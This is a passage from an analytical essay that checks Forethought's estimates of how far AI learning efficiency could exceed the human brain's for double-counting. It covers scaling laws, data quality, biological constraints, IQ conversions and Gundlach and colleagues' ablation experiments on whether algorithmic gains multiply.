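If the AI gains by studying for more hours, the gain comes from seeing more data points. The rebalancing calculation already puts no limit on the number of data points, and it arrives at 8.4X the brain's number at the same loss and 3,000X at the same compute. Tripling the study hours therefore adds nothing. The extra hours would also use more compute, since each data point uses some. On this reading the 3X is double-counting in the strict sense, and half an OOM should be subtracted from both the low and high ends of the total.

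The other reading is that the AI makes better use of the same hours. The brain's 10²⁴ FLOP covers all 10⁹ seconds of the 30 years, including sleep, meals and television. If only a third of those seconds teach anything that helps with AI research, a learner that fills every second with useful material learns three times as much from the same compute. Each data point is then worth three of the old ones on average, which is a quality gain of q = 3 that multiplies exactly with rebalancing.

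The second reading is the consistent one, because the brain's compute and its 10⁹ data points both include the idle hours and the time an expert spent on poetry and history. But this reading assumes that those hours are worthless for research, which is too strong. People who don't sleep learn badly, and much general knowledge is useful in a laboratory.

The 2025 list keeps relevance and quality apart, but other ways of dividing up data put the line elsewhere. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage:

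- Quantity means more data of a kind the developer already has.
- Quality means data that shows the same skills at a higher level, and includes filtering out bad data.
- Coverage means data on skills that were missing.

Removing poetry from an AI researcher's education is close to filtering, and replacing it with more machine learning might count as an increase in quantity or coverage. A forecaster who uses a data-quality estimate based on these categories and also keeps the old entry for relevance could easily count the filtering twice.

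Strict selection also creates an interaction, because it leaves less data to train on. Even with q = 100, the rebalanced learner needs about 4 × 10¹¹ data points on the brain's compute, or nearly 400 human lifetimes' worth (own calculation). All of it has to be new and a hundred times better than ordinary experience. If the supply runs out, the learner has to reuse data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes an earlier law for this case, in which "effective data" replaces the raw number of tokens. Under that law, repeated passes bring diminishing returns and cannot raise the effective data above a fixed ceiling. Repeated data is therefore worth less than the exact result assumes, so relevance, quality and quantity weaken each other once good material is scarce.

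### Does quality really act like quantity?

The exact result holds only if data quality acts as a plain multiplier on the amount of data. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues at Meta and Iowa State University tried something similar in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024). They replaced the number of training tokens with "effective training tokens", which depend on how varied the text is and on another model's measure of how synthetic it is. They trained over 200 models with 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the resulting formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on eight reasoning tasks. This gives the general idea some support, but a correlation across many models doesn't show whether the multiplier stays the same as models grow.

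Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) ran a more direct test in *Scaling Laws Revisited*. They took clean text, replaced half of the tokens in some samples with random ones, and defined quality Q as the share of samples left intact. At each of seven quality levels from 0.5 to 1, they trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, three times each, for 63 runs in all. They then fitted a law in which the data penalty is B / (D^β Q^γ).

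For language modelling, β was 0.396 and γ was 0.401. Because the exponents are almost equal, cutting data quality by a given proportion has nearly the same effect as cutting quantity by that proportion. For example, spoiling half the samples did about as much harm as throwing half of them away (own calculation, with the useful amount of data equal to D × Q^(γ/β) and γ/β equal to 1.01).

In the formula Subramanyam and colleagues use, the exponents on data quality (γ) and on the amount of data are both about 0.4 for language modelling. The ratio of the two converts quality into an effective amount of data. Because that ratio is about 1, the effective amount of data falls about as fast as quality does, and by this measure language modelling shows no special robustness to damaged data. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the effective amount falls more slowly than quality because γ is well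 below 1, but the rate depends on both exponents.

In machine translation, γ/β is about 0.69, so spoiling half the samples is like losing only 38% of the data. When the language models are tested on text from a different source, the ratio is about 0.86, which is like losing 45% (own calculations from the fitted exponents).

The plots were similar across the three dataset sizes, which supports treating q as independent of D. But each task had only one model size, so the experiment can't show whether q is the same for large and small models. It also covers only a factor of two in quality, all below the level of ordinary clean text. Forethought's quality gain goes up to 300X above ordinary human teaching, and we can't learn much about how far a perfect textbook beats a good one from random tokens in web text.

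*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), which trained models to write short Python programs, argues that better data can change the shape of the scaling law as well as multiply the effective amount of data. It cites TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories for teaching English to very small networks. Suppose better data raised β from 0.28 to 0.30. That would be worth about 4X as much data at 10⁹ data points and 7X at 10¹² (own calculation: q = D^(0.02/0.28)). A quality gain measured on small training runs would then understate the gain on large ones, and the product would be too low. The filtering results described earlier suggest the opposite, since selection helped less as compute rose. So q can plausibly rise or fall with scale, depending on what the developer does to the data.

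The compute needed to produce better data is a bigger problem at the top of the range. Forethought's 2026 essay points out that most past improvements in data quality drew on human work, either by filtering the internet or by paying experts for demonstrations. AI that has passed the best humans can't do that. It has to construct better data itself, for example by thinking for a long time about each demonstration, which takes compute.

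The compute used to generate better training data could offset much of the gain from its quality. As a rough example, suppose a model the same size as the learner, with N parameters, generates 100 tokens for each one kept. At 2N FLOP per generated token, each training token takes 200N FLOP to produce. Adding the 6N FLOP needed to train on it brings the total to 206N, or 34X the compute of training alone. A 300X gain in quality then shrinks to less than 9X (own calculation). A developer who used the same data in many training runs would spread the generation compute across them and keep more of the gain.

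Forethought thinks this will slow progress, but probably not by much. Data in many areas has already been approaching the level of top human experts, and if software progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Forethought also acknowledges that much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress may really have come from better data. A forecaster who multiplies an algorithmic gain taken from past trends by a gain from data quality may therefore be counting the same improvement twice.

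### How undertrained is the brain?

The law's rating of the brain is the doubtful part of the comparison, because the brain lies far outside the range of the training runs used to fit the law. The 2022 models had up to about 16 billion parameters and saw at least 5 billion tokens. The brain has 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them and, by this count, fewer data points than any of them. The low-compute run in the comparison, with 255 million parameters and 8.4 billion data points, is well within the range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the original advice on how to split compute held under various changes to the analysis.

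*Chinchilla Scaling* found five runs that the law fitted badly, all of them models with very little data for their size (less than 0.4 tokens per parameter). Some of the larger models in that group had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar compute. Nobody knows why, and Besiroglu and colleagues left the five out of their main fit. If models with so little data really do that badly, the brain is even less efficient than the law implies and the gain from rebalancing is bigger. The coupled law in *Skaling* also gives a bigger gain. But later experiments with a fixed supply of data have found ways for larger models to make good use of it. In any case, the brain has 0.00001 data points per synapse, which is 40,000X below even those five runs.

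The best ratio of data to model size also depends on the kind of learner. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that models that learn to fill in text, rather than predict the next token, should be smaller and get 2.2–6.7X more data than Chinchilla prescribes. Both kinds of model are neural networks trained on text. A brain differs from a transformer in far more ways, and Forethought acknowledges that the brain's best ratio might be completely different.

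The least certain input is the assumed rate of one data point per second. A person's eyes and ears take in much more than one word's worth of information each second, although most of it repeats what came just before. The table shows the results for higher rates (own calculation, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ seconds).

| Data points per second | Gain in OOMs, 2022 constants | Gain in OOMs, corrected constants | Gain in OOMs if the brain's compute stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, 2022 constants |
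|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.7 | −0.5 |

The two middle columns assume that the brain's compute rises with its data, as a language model's would. At 1,000 data points a second, this takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 600 times Forethought's figure for the brain. The last column assumes that the brain somehow processes all that data with only Forethought's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The negative number in that column means that the brain would already beat an optimal run, so rebalancing would gain nothing.

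The middle columns also cover the possibility that the brain takes in one data point a second but learns as much from it as a language model learns from 1,000. This is quite plausible, because people learn new skills from far fewer examples than current AI systems need. In its 2026 essay, Forethought expects people to still have this advantage when AI first matches human researchers.

Forethought's numbers seem to imply that the brain's data points are worth far more than ordinary ones. ASARA reaches the level of a human expert with 10²⁸ FLOP. If its training is compute-optimal under the 2022 law, its avoidable loss is about 0.054. A brain with 10⁹ ordinary data points can't get below 1.240, however many synapses it has. For the brain to match ASARA, each of its data points would have to be worth about 120,000 ordinary ones. It would then have the equivalent of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ data points, or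 about one per synapse, and would be only mildly undertrained. Rebalancing would give 0.9 OOMs instead of 4.7, or 0.4 with the corrected constants (own calculation: 10¹⁴ synapses, 10⁹ data points, and the same loss as an optimal run of 10²⁸ FLOP).

This calculation is shaky too. It extrapolates the law well beyond any compute budget in the original experiments, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found noticeable errors with a gap of only 50X. It also assumes that people and AI systems with equal research ability have equal loss, and that the brain follows the same law as a language model apart from the value of its data. Evolution may have supplied some of that value by building in knowledge that a language model has to learn.

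But the 4.7 OOMs depend on the same law, plus the assumption that a second of human experience is worth one token. If that were true, the brain would be equal under this law to a language model with 255 million parameters, which is smaller than GPT-2. The brain can't be both that bad and 10,000X more efficient than ASARA. Under this law, the better the brain is at learning from limited data, the less it would gain from more. The bottom of Forethought's range for "more data" (10X) therefore looks much easier to defend than the top (100,000X).

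## Freedom from biological limits: four gains that may overlap

The other four gains on Forethought's list concern the brain's algorithm: dropping biological constraints, going beyond human variation, a better learning algorithm, and better coordination. Together they account for 2 of the 4 OOMs at the low end of the total and 5.5 of the 14 at the high end. No formula links them the way a scaling law links model size and data. To check for overlap, one has to take them in pairs and ask what each would add if the other were already in place.

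### Constraints and the learning algorithm

Forethought names three biological constraints: slow signals, no weight sharing, and learning rules that use only nearby activity. The last two are closely tied, because a network that shares one weight between many places has to pool what it learned at all of them and then update every copy. A synapse that responds only to its neighbours can't do that. Removing either constraint therefore helps more when the other is also removed, so it makes sense that Forethought gave the whole group one factor.

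Faster signals are a slightly odd entry because they cut the time needed to learn something but not the number of operations, and headroom is about operations. The gain has to come from algorithms that slow signals rule out, such as ones with many sequential steps. Forethought does describe slow signals as a limit on which algorithms the brain could use.

The clearest overlap is between dropping constraints and having a better learning algorithm. Someone estimating how much the brain's learning algorithm could improve would probably think first of gradient descent, the non-local rule that trains modern AI, but that is already counted under dropping constraints. Forethought also argues that better algorithms must exist because the brain's has to fit in the genome, but genome size is a biological constraint too. With these two removed, the better-algorithm category still includes evolution's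 poor search and the option of coding knowledge in directly.

The two headings can be separated at the best learning algorithm that brain tissue could run. The first covers the gain from the actual brain to that algorithm, which evolution failed to find. The second covers the further gain from that algorithm to the best one that computer chips could run, which comes from escaping biological limits. These gains can't overlap, because the second starts where the first ends. But the second factor then has to be a guess about improving on an already excellent learner, and Forethought's guesses are about improving on an ordinary brain.

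### What human variation measures

Forethought converts the gain from human variation into compute by treating about 30 IQ points as equivalent to one doubling of the compute used in a lifetime of learning.

The 30 points probably come from brain size, since estimates based on it give similar figures. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one such estimate. A brain one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Ten times the brain volume is about 20 such steps, which gives 6 standard deviations, or 90 IQ points. That is 27 points per doubling. Davidson had earlier used a similar relationship in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, where a brain 3X bigger adds about 60 points, or 38 per doubling.

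The table shows what 100 IQ points would be worth under different conversions (own calculation, with 15 points per standard deviation).

| Basis of the conversion | IQ points per 10X compute | Value of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's earlier brain-size figure | 126 | 6X |
| Forethought's rough calculation | 100 | 10X |
| Brain size, correlation of 0.3 | 90 | 13X |
| Brain size, correlation of 0.24 | 72 | 24X |
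| Brain size, correlation of 0.3, with data growing in step | 45 | 170X |
| Language models on human exams | 15 | 5 million X |

The correlation of 0.24 comes from *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), which combined 194 samples with over 26,000 people. The last row uses Redwood Research's comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose exam scores differed by about one standard deviation with a roughly 10–30X difference in effective compute. Exam scores are a poor stand-in for IQ, and every row extrapolates a long way. Still, most of the conversions equate 100 IQ points with a gain of more than 10X, so Forethought's 3–10X looks low if 100 points are available.

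A gain measured in compute need not come from extra compute, since algorithmic improvements are also measured by their compute-equivalent gain. Whether there is double-counting depends on what the best mutations would change in the brain.

If the gain came from a bigger brain, it wouldn't be an improvement in efficiency, because a bigger brain uses more compute both to learn and to think. But the correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, so brain size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in IQ. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* also reports a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. Most of the differences in intelligence between people must therefore come from something else.

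*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) tries to explain why people differ greatly in what they can do even though their brains differ by less than 2X in number of neurons, which should hardly matter under a scaling law. One proposed explanation is that harmful mutations make neural signals noisier, which would damage long chains of reasoning more than object recognition. Computer chips don't have this noise, so the gain from avoiding it would belong under biological constraints, and would run out once no harmful mutations were left. Another possibility is that some people's brains have better wiring, which would be a better learning algorithm. The essay presents this as less likely because differences in architecture should come in jumps, while IQ varies smoothly.

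With noise-free hardware and the best possible learning algorithm, the best human mutations would have little left to add. The variation gain is separate only if it comes first, taking a typical expert to the level of the best possible human, and the later gains start from there. It is also smaller if Forethought's 100 points start from an average person and the expert is already at 130, because only 70 points then remain, a gain of 5X instead of 10X (own calculation).

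The brain-size conversion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the brain is severely undertrained. Under the 2022 scaling law, with one data point per second, doubling the brain's synapses would reduce its avoidable loss by about 0.1%, while doubling its data would reduce it by about 18% (own calculation). People with bigger brains should then gain almost nothing from the extra size. So either something else causes the correlation between brain size and IQ, such as genes that affect both, or the brain is much less undertrained than the law implies. A forecaster can't comfortably use brain size to put a value on IQ and also claim the full 100,000X for more data.

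### Coordination

Better coordination could mean better teamwork or shared learning. Better teamwork lets a group of trained systems achieve more without changing how efficiently each one is trained. Redwood Research treats coordination this way, including a 2X gain from it in an estimate of how fast AI researchers would work, along with longer hours and faster thinking. Combining that estimate with Forethought's headroom estimate would count coordination twice.

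Shared learning belongs under learning efficiency. If a thousand copies each learn something different and pool the results, one system gains the experience of all thousand. But that experience is more data, and the rebalancing calculation already allows for as many data points as the learner can use.

Teamwork arguably belongs on the list, because Forethought's simulation measures software improvements by how many extra parallel copies they are worth, and better teamwork can be measured that way. But Forethought also estimates that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. If the 3–10X for coordination refers to a team's output, it is worth only about 1.7–3.2X in training efficiency (own calculation, taking the square roots of 3 and 10), or a quarter to half an OOM.

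### Lifespan under two headings

One overlap is between the algorithm gains and the data gains. Forethought attributes the brain's lack of data to short lifespans, which it counts among the "hard biological constraints". Someone estimating the gain from removing biological constraints could reasonably include longer training time, which is already the reason for the "more data" gain. Because the range for constraints goes no higher than 100X, this double-counting could inflate the total by at most 2 OOMs.

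The named constraints can also involve training time in less obvious ways. Faster neurons would let a brain take in more data in the same lifetime. Weight sharing also raises the ratio of data to parameters. A brain that learns to detect edges separately at a thousand places in its field of view needs a thousand sets of synapses, each learning from a small share of the data. With weight sharing, one set would learn from all of it. Some of the benefit of weight sharing is therefore the same as that of rebalancing, though it may help in other ways.

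### How much the overlaps could remove

The table shows what happens to the four algorithm gains if one accepts the overlaps one after another (own calculation from Forethought's ranges).

| Assumption, added to those above it | Low end (OOMs) | High end (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| All four gains are separate | 2 | 5.5 |
| Dropping constraints already includes the better algorithm | 1.5 | 4 |
| It also includes human variation | 1 | 3 |
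| Coordination isn't learning efficiency | 0.5 | 2 |

If the data gains stay the same, the last row would reduce the total gain over the human brain from 4–14 OOMs to 2.5–10.5 OOMs. The new upper end is close to the 10 that Forethought chose, but the lower end also falls.

The last row is probably too harsh. Fixing evolution's failure to find a good design would still leave the limits of living tissue, and vice versa. The gains could also strengthen each other, as weight sharing and non-local learning do. A very complicated learning algorithm might be useless in a slow, noisy brain but very valuable on a chip. If forecasters guessed its value by imagining it in an ordinary brain, multiplying the gains would give too low an estimate.

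The ranges may also be too narrow, as one of Forethought's readers objected. For instance, the exam-based conversion would raise the variation gain far above 10X. Removing overlaps therefore corrects the sum of these guesses but doesn't establish 10.5 OOMs as a ceiling.

### Combining the brain's strengths with AI's

Forethought adds the gains over the brain to the gap between ASARA and the brain. Adding them assumes that AI can keep its existing advantages, such as weight sharing and huge datasets, while copying whatever the brain does better.

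Let a be the combined multiplier for what AI already does better than the brain, and b the multiplier for what the brain does better than AI. Let n be the multiplier for improvements that neither has yet. The brain is then b/a times as efficient as ASARA, and the best possible learner is a × n times as efficient as the brain. The total headroom above ASARA is

(b / a) × (a × n) = b × n

AI's existing advantages make the first gap smaller and the second larger by the same factor, so these advantages cancel out when the two gaps are added and aren't counted twice.

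The formula shows how large b, the brain's unknown strengths, has to be. If ASARA already has the full gains from dropping constraints (0.5–2 OOMs) and from having enough data (1–5 OOMs), then a is 1.5–7 OOMs. With a first gap of 4 OOMs, b has to be 5.5–11 OOMs, or between about 300,000X and 100 billion X (own calculation). The more a lack of data holds the brain back, the larger its other strengths have to be. It is hard to believe that strengths nobody has identified are worth 100 billion X, which is another reason to doubt the top of the range for more data. ASARA may have only part of the gain from dropping constraints, which would make b smaller.

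The total is also correct only if b stays the same when a is in place, but some of the brain's strengths may depend on local learning or scarce data. Suppose they are worth 6 OOMs in a brain but only 4 in a system with shared weights and gradient descent. The headroom is then 2 OOMs smaller than the sum, even though no gain is counted twice. More careful definitions can't remove this interaction. Measuring it would require building a learner with both sets of strengths. The strengths could also be worth more in combination, for instance if a method that the brain can run only slowly and noisily works much better on a chip.

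### Is the human advantage real?

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts children's early exposure at 10⁷–10⁸ words, against 10¹²–10¹³ for many large language models, a gap of 4–6 orders of magnitude. It is more informative to compare people with models trained on a child's amount of data. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any of the grammar benchmarks it covers, although much of what they do learn comes from the first 10 million.

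*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) gives the example of rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. Models trained on 10 million words do better than chance, as four-year-olds do. With 100 million words, they level off at about 75%, while children reach 90% by age six.

Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) found that children's word learning accelerates as they hear more language, while language models get constant proportional returns, even when trained on speech addressed to children. If this holds more widely, no single multiplier describes the human advantage, because it depends on how much the learner has already learned.

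Part of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. *Baby Scale* (2026) lists the nature of the data as a likely cause, alongside architecture and training, and children hear words together with sights, other sounds and touch. Learners also differ in what they already know. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) disguised objects such as ladders and spikes in a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognise them. The time people needed to finish rose from less than two minutes to more than twenty. Removing most of these cues hardly affected an AI agent learning from scratch, since it had never relied on them.

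Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain has a real learning advantage even after accounting for prior experience. He points out that people born blind or deafblind are about as capable as anyone else, although vision supplies nearly all of the brain's sensory data. He also notes that no existing general-purpose algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, then learn to drive a real car from 30 hours of practice. These are good arguments against the claim that prior experience explains everything, but they don't quantify the advantage.

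The brain's size could explain only a small part of the 4–6 OOM gap. Bigger models need less data for the same result, but under the 2022 scaling law, even an infinitely large model needs only about 8.5X less data than a compute-optimal one (own calculation from α = 0.34 and β = 0.28).

All this evidence is about data, but Forethought's first gap is about compute. A learner can save data by spending more compute on each experience. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did this by simulating the consequences of possible moves and repeatedly reanalysing old games. If the brain also saves data by using more compute, copying it would help AI when data is scarce but might not reduce the compute needed for training. Children's grammar scores can't be used to confirm the 10,000X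 advantage in compute, which still rests on assumed figures for the brain and for ASARA.

Evolution may also have supplied some of the advantage as built-in knowledge. The estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime excludes the compute evolution used to find that knowledge, so the comparison overstates the brain's efficiency. The knowledge must be compact, because the genome holds only about 750 megabytes (own calculation: 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each). An AI developer who found an equivalent could reuse it in every training run. But Forethought also gives coding in knowledge directly as an example of a better learning algorithm. If the same built-in knowledge helps close the gap between ASARA and the brain and is then counted again as a gain beyond the brain, that part of the total is double-counted in the strict sense.

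## An experiment on whether language-model improvements multiply

Researchers can test whether the gains from several language-model improvements multiply because they can still train the old designs, whereas nobody can rebuild a human brain to run such a test. Gundlach and colleagues did this in a paper first posted in November 2025 and later revised. They measured the gains from several past improvements one at a time, then compared the product of those gains with the gain from all the improvements together.

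### Removing parts from a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation they swapped one component for an alternative, retrained the model, and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain of each newer component.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
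|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (turns a unit's input into its output) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17X |
| Positional encoding (tracks word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44X |
| Normalisation (rescales signals inside the network), position | After each block | Before each block | 1.87X |
| Normalisation, type | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09X |
| Learning-rate schedule (how step size changes during training) | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05X |
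| Optimizer (adjusts the parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67X |

They then built a "Retro" transformer that went back to the older activation function, positional encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule all at once but kept the newer optimizer. Based on the separate gains, the modern transformer should have been 3.55X more efficient than the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33X.

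They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM. The separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7X, but the measured gain was 7.9X. For both combined comparisons, they trained families of models, with transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They fitted a line to the best loss each family reached at each level of compute, then calculated the gain from the distance between the lines.

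In log space, the two shortfalls are almost the same size (own calculation from the four multipliers).

| Comparison | Predicted | Measured | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro transformer to modern transformer | 0.55 OOMs | 0.12 OOMs | 0.43 OOMs |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 1.34 OOMs | 0.90 OOMs | 0.44 OOMs |

About 97% of the shortfall in the LSTM comparison therefore comes from the four later components. Gundlach and colleagues made the prediction by multiplying the 3.55X by the gain from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, which must have been about 6.1X (21.7 / 3.55). The measured figures imply 5.9X for the same step (7.9 / 1.33). The LSTM, the Retro transformer and the modern transformer form a sequence, and gains measured in sequence multiply by definition. The LSTM comparison is therefore not a second piece of evidence that gains fail to multiply, and it doesn't test whether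 the switch to transformers interacts with the later components.

### How large is the shortfall?

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that old and new components work badly together, like a Model T engine in a modern car. The mismatch would have to be very large to explain their results. Moving normalisation back to its old position makes training 1.87X less efficient, while reverting all four components, including normalisation, makes it only 1.33X less efficient. So once normalisation is back in its old position, reverting the other three would have to make training about 1.4X *more* efficient (own calculation: 1.87 / 1.33).

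That is possible, but differences in measurement may also explain part of the shortfall. The separate gains come from a single model size, with 20 training tokens per parameter and usually three learning rates. The combined gain comes from many model sizes, with 40 tokens per parameter and a more thorough search for the best learning rate. The fitted lines also use only points from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, whereas a transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. The 1.33X figure therefore depends on extending both lines tenfold below the smallest compute used to fit them.

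In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report a combined gain of 2.7X, using individual training curves instead of fitted lines. This is probably the fairer comparison with the separate ablations. It is still below the predicted 3.55X, but the shortfall is only 0.12 OOMs instead of 0.43 (own calculation). The experiment supports the claim that the product was too high, but it doesn't settle whether the factor was 1.3 or 2.7.

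Tuning alone can produce differences of this size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made a training recipe that many papers use as a baseline up to 2X faster by changing only the learning rate. Many optimizers have a published gain of 2X over AdamW, but none that they tested beat a well-tuned AdamW by more than 1.4X. Multiplying two of the published 2X gains would be double-counting in the strict sense, because it would count the same tuning twice.

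Adding improvements to an old system is closer to what a forecaster imagines than removing them from a finished one. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports a small test that added two refinements to an optimizer called Muon. On a transformer with 350 million parameters, standard Muon reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.60. One refinement lowered it to 16.52, the other to 16.57, and both together to 16.51. The separate reductions add up to 0.11, but the combined reduction was 0.09. On another architecture, Gated DeltaNet, the pair did no better than the better refinement alone. These differences are small enough that noise could matter, but they suggest that whether two improvements work well together can depend on the architecture.

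### Gains that change with scale

The 7.9X gain over the LSTM applies only at a loss of 5.3. At a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29X gain. They extrapolate to a gain of about 77X at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

The gain grows because the two scaling lines have different slopes. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, the LSTM's remaining loss falls in proportion to C^−0.067, where C is training compute, and the modern transformer's falls in proportion to C^−0.093. At equal loss, the gain therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is now the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4 (own calculation from the fitted exponents).

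A change in how developers split compute between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, and the Chinchilla work corrected this in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the correction gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7X at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46X at 10²⁵ (own calculation from the formula), so a small experiment would have missed nearly all of the gain. The formula assumes that developers would have kept following the 2020 advice at every scale, which is doubtful.

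At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over the LSTM at 3,360X:

- 352X from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that follows the 2020 advice.
- 3.7X from switching to the Chinchilla split.
- About 2.6X from everything else, which is the measured 1.33X times an assumed 2X for mixture-of-experts models. These use only some of their parameters for each token.

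The gains from the LSTM replacement and the Chinchilla split make up 88% of the total in log space. If Gundlach and colleagues had used the predicted 3.55X instead of the measured 1.33X, the total would have been about 9,000X (own calculation: 3,360 × 3.55 / 1.33). That choice affects the total much less than the slopes of the two lines do. The exponent test described earlier held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and gave totals from 485X to 35,860X. If that loss is not held fixed, the same change in the exponents gives totals from 17X to 2.16 million X.

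The total also depends on whether the gain is measured upward or downward. At a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the published fits give an upward gain of about 1,400X, which is how much more compute the LSTM would need to match the Retro transformer. The downward gain, which is how much less compute the transformer would need to match an LSTM with that budget, is about 230X (own calculation from the rounded fits). The paper's corresponding total of 1,309X is close to the upward figure. That makes it more relevant to Forethought's headroom than the small ablations, but it is also far more speculative.

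Mixture-of-experts models may add more than the flat 2X. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that, across over 300 trained models, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers grew as a power law with compute. A model with 17.5 billion parameters had an advantage of more than 7X. Replacing the 2X with 7X would raise the total to about 12,000X (own calculation: 3,360 × 7 / 2), although developers in 2023 didn't necessarily know how to build such an efficient model.

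Other gains shrink with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimizers beat AdamW by about 1.4X at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1X at 1.2 billion. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, the source of the earlier filtering example, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared about 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions. The raw text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute, where models had gone over it many times. They predict that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, raw text could overtake a standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 100X the compute of the training run Forethought assumes for ASARA, so filtering could stay useful for a long time.

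The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Suppose a developer invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer wouldn't grow, because they assume it is 2X at every scale.

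This complicates forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which compute stays fixed. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400X (4.3 OOMs) with growing compute and 155X (2.2 OOMs) with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. So about half the OOMs came from running the new methods at larger scale. But Forethought points out that today's larger computers may have made it possible to find improvements that nobody could have found at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the past rate at fixed compute may not be a good guide to the future rate.

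### The earlier estimate of 22,000X

Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain a much-cited estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Ho and colleagues got this estimate by fitting a version of the 2022 scaling law to about 231 published language models, not by testing individual improvements. They assumed that software made each parameter and each token more useful by a constant percentage every year.

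Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gave a gain of about 22,000X. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and said they hadn't directly observed a gain of even 10,000X in their data. They warned that some improvements depend on scale, and that they couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. They estimated the transformer's contribution at 7.2X, with a range of 3.3X to 45.7X.

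A model based on calendar years can count gains from growing compute as gains from new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a transformer whose advantage over an LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because training runs get bigger. Ho and colleagues' method would count this as an extra 10x of algorithmic progress, even if nobody had improved an algorithm in those years.

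Gundlach and colleagues say the earlier estimate of 22,000X is only 6.5X their own 3,360X. The gap is probably larger. They treat the 22,000X as covering 2012 to 2023, but eleven years at the 2.83X a year they attribute to Ho and colleagues would give about 93,000X, which is 28X their total (own calculation). Both totals are so uncertain that even a close match wouldn't be strong confirmation.

Ho returned to the question in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepted that scale-dependent improvements probably explain much of the measured progress. But Ho was wary of extrapolating so far from small models, and pointed out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data seemed to Ho a more natural explanation for those recent gains.

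### How much came from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed dataset, so their experiments couldn't show the benefit of changing the training data. They cite a gain of up to 3X from the literature but leave it out of the 3,360X. They include it in a separate estimate for small models, multiplying 7.9X by 2X for mixture-of-experts models, 3X for data and about 1.6X for tokenizers to get 75.8X. These gains were also measured separately, so by their own findings the product could be too high.

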